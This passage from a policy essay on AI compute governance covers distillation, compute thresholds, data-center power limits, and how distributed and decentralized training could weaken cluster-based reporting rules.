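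Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, arguing that the company would also have expanded the compute it uses for experiments. If so, a rule on clusters would cover an important cause of the acceleration, while a threshold on the FLOP used to train a single model could miss it.

### Copying instead of training

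Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag, even though the gap in training compute has grown. The basic model predicts a constant lag when the spending gap stays the same. Since the gap widened, something else probably helped open-weight models keep up.

One candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not by the tenfold needed to close the typical gap between a frontier company and its poorer rivals. A fivefold saving would cut the $64 million actor's delay in the example from two years to ten months. The savings shrink as the copy gets smaller. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled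 version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A leader can also block distillation by keeping its best model private, but that doesn't stop a rival from waiting for training to get cheaper.

Small models are already enough for some kinds of harm. In the RAND paper *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analyzed more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated how much computing power AI would need to carry out past disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns. A cluster of ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign and costs a few thousand dollars second-hand.

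Lowering the legal thresholds would not solve this, because ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system took more compute than any of the campaigns. Puri's evidence is limited because developers may tune models to the benchmarks, and it isn't proven that models this small could run all the campaigns well. The harms are also less extreme than those that worry Pilz and colleagues most. Still, compute governance can do little against fraud and disinformation from a desktop machine.

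### Using the time

Pilz and colleagues conclude that if the worst risks do come from the models trained with the most compute, overseeing the largest clusters lets a government see dangerous capabilities first. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Pilz add that this works "at least for a time."

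Pilz and his coauthors call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or careless actors the critical period, and most of their advice is about how to use it. Developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, tell governments what they find and protect the weights from theft. Governments could restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Leading developers could also use their stronger models for defense, for example to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

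Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks much like such a period, though Pilz does not make the comparison. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability, withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but left it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

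Anthropic ended the restriction itself after about two months, without waiting for the flaws to be fixed. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders needed more time. According to a November report in Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. A head start in finding flaws helps much less if people can't repair them as quickly.

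Software can be patched, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that defense will always be possible. Even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped design, and a leader could hardly use its best model for defense if nobody could control that model. For such cases they consider stronger measures, including moratoria on specific research and a coordinated pause among developers. A pause works best while few actors have the capability, but the access effect keeps increasing their number. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and Pilz and colleagues concede that even this might not fully control the spread of the capability.

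### The dispute over training compute

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the strongest general case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers also improve finished models in ways that add little or nothing to training compute, such as by giving them tools or letting them compute for longer before they answer. If a government must use a threshold, Hooker would prefer one that adjusts as frontier models advance and is combined with other measures of risk in an index.

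Later models show that capability can rise after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. A careful rule would count the operations used in this training too. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, and no training threshold covers that compute. The example also weakens the assumption that a given level of performance, measured here by pretraining loss, brings a given capability.

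In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest use of thresholds, as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. They would choose safeguards based on tests of what a model can do. Training compute suits this filtering role because it roughly tracks capability, costs little to measure and can be estimated before training starts.

This answer works for frontier models, which exceed the filter's compute threshold by a wide margin however much they improve afterward. It works poorly when someone reproduces the same capability two years later with too little compute to reach the threshold. The shift to inference, the compute used to run finished models, also weakens rules on clusters less than rules on models. Pilz and colleagues note that compute limits how many copies of a model a developer can run, so anyone who wants to run a powerful model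 at scale still needs a large cluster.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests using pretraining loss, a measure of performance, to inform safety standards that developers would share. In Pilz's model, this would limit performance (*p*) instead of the number of operations, so better algorithms would not weaken the limit. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but objects that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. Scores are also difficult to compare between companies. They depend on the training data and on how each model splits text into pieces, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Finally,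 only the developer can supply the loss, whereas an outsider can work out an upper limit on a training run's operations from the number of chips and days.

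## What happens if training is spread over many sites?

A rule for large clusters works best if developers train their biggest models in one place. Pilz expects the need for electricity to make that harder. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues projected their growth rates forward to June 2030. At those rates, the leading system would have about two million AI chips, perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s and contain $200 billion of hardware. It would need 9 GW of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

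### Why one campus may not have enough power

The chips needed for the leading system in 2030 look obtainable. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that production could grow 1.3-fold to twofold a year, which gives 7.4 to 144 million AI chips in 2030. The leading system would use between 1% and 27% of that year's output.

The money looked attainable too, even with another $90 billion for the building. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for 2025, and Amazon more than $100 billion. Budgets have since grown, with the four largest cloud companies spending $413 billion in 2025 and likely to spend $600 to $700 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). But Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a 9 GW site would cost about $360 billion. At the 2026 rate, that is more than two years of spending for the average company among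 the four. Pilz and colleagues add that AI products would have to earn enough to justify the spending.

They were more worried about power, because no known industrial site used several gigawatts. They thought a 2 GW system in 2028 was likely feasible, but expected a 9 GW system to face problems with permits, equipment supply and local opposition.

Pilz led a RAND report on this problem, *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, 2025). According to the key findings reproduced in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, compared with a total capacity of 88 GW for all data centers in 2022. A single training run could need 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, though developers could divide the load among several locations. In regions such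 as Virginia, a new grid connection took four to seven years. Epoch AI separately forecasts 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs of 2030.

So far, builders have found power faster than Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation required. In November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is roughly 1.2 GW with cooling, whereas Pilz and colleagues had projected 1 GW for June 2027. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in spring 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling, compared with a projected 2 GW for June 2028.

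Reaching 9 GW would still take a more than threefold increase. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so a giant site planned for 2030 might not be listed yet. But if it needed a new grid connection with a wait like Virginia's, its owner would have had to apply by mid-2026. Generating power on site avoids the queue, and RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* concludes that faster permits and better use of existing lines could add a lot of capacity.

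Developers could instead divide the training run among many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. The sites planned for 2028 are consistent with this.

### Why distance matters less than it did

In a method called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each batch, every group computes how its copy should change, and the groups average these changes to keep the copies identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips exchange updates several times per second, so developers put them in one building with very fast links.

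Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, show how slow links between sites leave chips idle. If a batch takes 4 seconds to process and exchanging updates over the public internet takes 60 seconds, the chips compute for only 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6.25% of the time. Exchanging updates less often would help, but if developers do this naively, the copies of the model drift apart and the model gets worse.

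DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a training method from 2023 that limits this damage. Each site trains its own copy for up to 500 batches, using one optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers. The sites then share the overall change each has made, and a second optimizer combines these changes into one update. Every site starts the next round from the updated model. In the example, the chips now compute for 2,000 seconds between exchanges:

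2,000 s / (2,000 s + 60 s) ≈ 97%

In early tests, the method produced models at least as good as those from ordinary training, and it worked better as models grew. But Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear whether such training can keep up with the frontier. The method allows slower links between sites, but the chips inside each site still need fast ones if the model is too big for a single chip. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, had finished a training job more than 20 times faster than training with conventional synchronization.

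This progress makes the cap on communication between chips, which Sastry and colleagues discussed, less effective. If sites need to exchange updates only every half hour, the cap would have to be very strict to prevent joint training. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory.

### One company with several large sites

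Kryś and colleagues distinguish two situations that writers often confuse. They call it distributed training when one organization coordinates a run across distant data centers, and decentralized training when many owners contribute machines and no central body is in charge. Pilz uses "decentralized" for the first situation, so readers can easily mistake remarks about large companies for remarks about volunteers' computers.

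Companies already train models across several sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, on several AI supercomputers, and Kryś and colleagues add Gemini 1.5. These were frontier models, so in these cases multi-site training did not lag behind the frontier. Neither company has published the distances between its sites. Public reports almost never describe the network between clusters, so outsiders can't reliably identify the largest multi-site run of 2026.

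Power may not be the only motive for spreading training over many sites, since companies did so before anyone needed several gigawatts. In their conference slides, Kryś and colleagues put a question mark after "power constraints". Google DeepMind presents Decoupled DiLoCo partly as a way to use idle chips wherever they are.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that analysts may have to judge a developer by its "aggregate compute capacity" rather than its best single supercomputer. This would make a large difference for Google. At the end of May 2026, its largest campus in Epoch AI's data had the computing power of about 310,000 H100s, less than half as much as Meta's Prometheus. Google's 13 operating campuses in the same data had the combined computing power of about 1.6 million H100s, twice as much as Prometheus.

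Pilz's own dataset can't show what happens when training is spread over many sites, because it counts chips together only if they are on the same campus. The team considered a definition with no distance limit but rejected it for lack of information about networks. They also left 36 entries out of the analysis because the chips were, or might have been, in more than one place.

A legal threshold for single data centers has the same gap. Suppose a company links four sites with 80,000 H100s each, and the law requires a report from any data center above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, as the revoked US executive order did.

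| | Each site | Four sites together |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Peak performance at 16 bits | 7.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s |
| Power, including cooling | 125 MW | 500 MW |
| Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% of full speed | 37 days | 9 days |

None of the sites has to be reported, although together they have 60% more computing power than Colossus had in March 2025. Even if the links between them slowed the training run by a tenth, it would take only about ten days. The company might spread training this way without intending to avoid the rule. In late 2025, Google had three campuses in and around Omaha with the equivalent of about 65,000, 80,000 and 92,000 H100s. Their combined computing power was well above the threshold, though no single campus reached it. Epoch AI doesn't record whether Google trained a single model across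 them.

A threshold on the operations used to train a model would still cover a training run spread over many sites, because it applies wherever the operations take place. But the regulator would lose the early notice it gets from cluster reports.

The company-wide reporting that Pilz and colleagues mention as an option would include the four sites. But a company's total can overstate the computing power it has for training, because it includes chips that serve customers and sites too poorly connected to train together. Pilz and colleagues say they would need data on bandwidth between sites to tell which sites could train together. The total can also understate that computing power, because it leaves out rented chips. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of sites owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack, so no single owner's total shows what Anthropic can train. A useful report would have to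 include the main users and the links between sites.

Most of the features that make compute governable remain in this case. Each of the four sites is still large enough to show up in permits and satellite images. One company directs the run, so a government knows whom to question or order to stop. The company also needs as many chips as before, from the same few suppliers. Kryś and colleagues expect multi-site training to mainly help the leading companies get around energy limits and strengthen their lead.

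If the company divided the same 320,000 chips among 20 sites, each would need about 25 MW, and Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find. Low-communication methods also make it more practical for a customer to divide a run among cloud providers, which is the weakness in customer checks described earlier. Kryś and colleagues don't know how likely anyone is to try this, but they think work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

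### Many owners with small machines

Pilz has written very little about training spread over many sites. Both *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and the RAND findings concern large training runs divided among data centers.

Startups have shown that training on scattered machines works at small scale. By mid-2025, Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. The machines training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 38 minutes. Both startups' models scored worse than conventionally trained ones of similar size, though the startups were mainly trying to show that the method worked. Kryś and colleagues also list Consilience, a training run for a 40-billion-parameter model.

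These projects have tiny resources by comparison. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main startups had raised about $145 million in total, while the four largest cloud companies spent nearly 3,000 times as much in 2025 alone. Volunteers could contribute more hardware than the startups can buy. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics processors and passed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. That is about a thousandth of the peak performance of Colossus 2. Even this overstates how useful volunteer hardware would be for training, which requires far more communication between machines than protein simulation does.

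Epoch AI finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, so the runs of 2026 are probably much larger than INTELLECT-1. Frontier training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If both rates continued, a pool of machines that started with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run would catch up in four to five years. But it would have to add machines extraordinarily fast, and Epoch AI concludes that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, even though the technique could work at that scale.

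Pools are better suited to reinforcement learning, where a model may make a thousand attempts for every update to its weights. Contributors can generate the attempts on their own machines and send back only the results and scores. Kryś and colleagues calculate that one high-end Apple computer has enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1. A pool could therefore start from a published model and improve it without paying for the most expensive stage of training. The results so far are modest. INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained this way, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be reinforcement learning methods in general.

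Governments would have much less control over a pool of home computers than over a company. A home computer has no substation or cooling tower to reveal it, and nobody has a good estimate of how much computing power all these machines could supply. In a full peer-to-peer network, machines could join without permission and training would continue when others left, so regulators would have no operator they could order to stop. As of mid-2025, no training system worked this way, although Prime Intellect had made it a goal. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because even a pool needs chips, better chips give it an advantage, and the supply chain is concentrated.

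*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic. It warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade. It also cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, which nobody could govern without controlling computers everywhere. The warning is plausible for pools that reach the frontier, but much less convincing for a company with several 100 MW sites, the kind of company that trains frontier models today.

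Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad. It could let people train models on private data without sharing it, and it could counter the concentration of power that Sastry and colleagues feared compute governance might cause. The danger comes more from older capabilities than from new ones. The central estimate in the previous section is that a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget reaches a given capability about 2.7 years after the leader. A decentralized pool of that size could do the same, and there might be nobody to hold responsible for the model.
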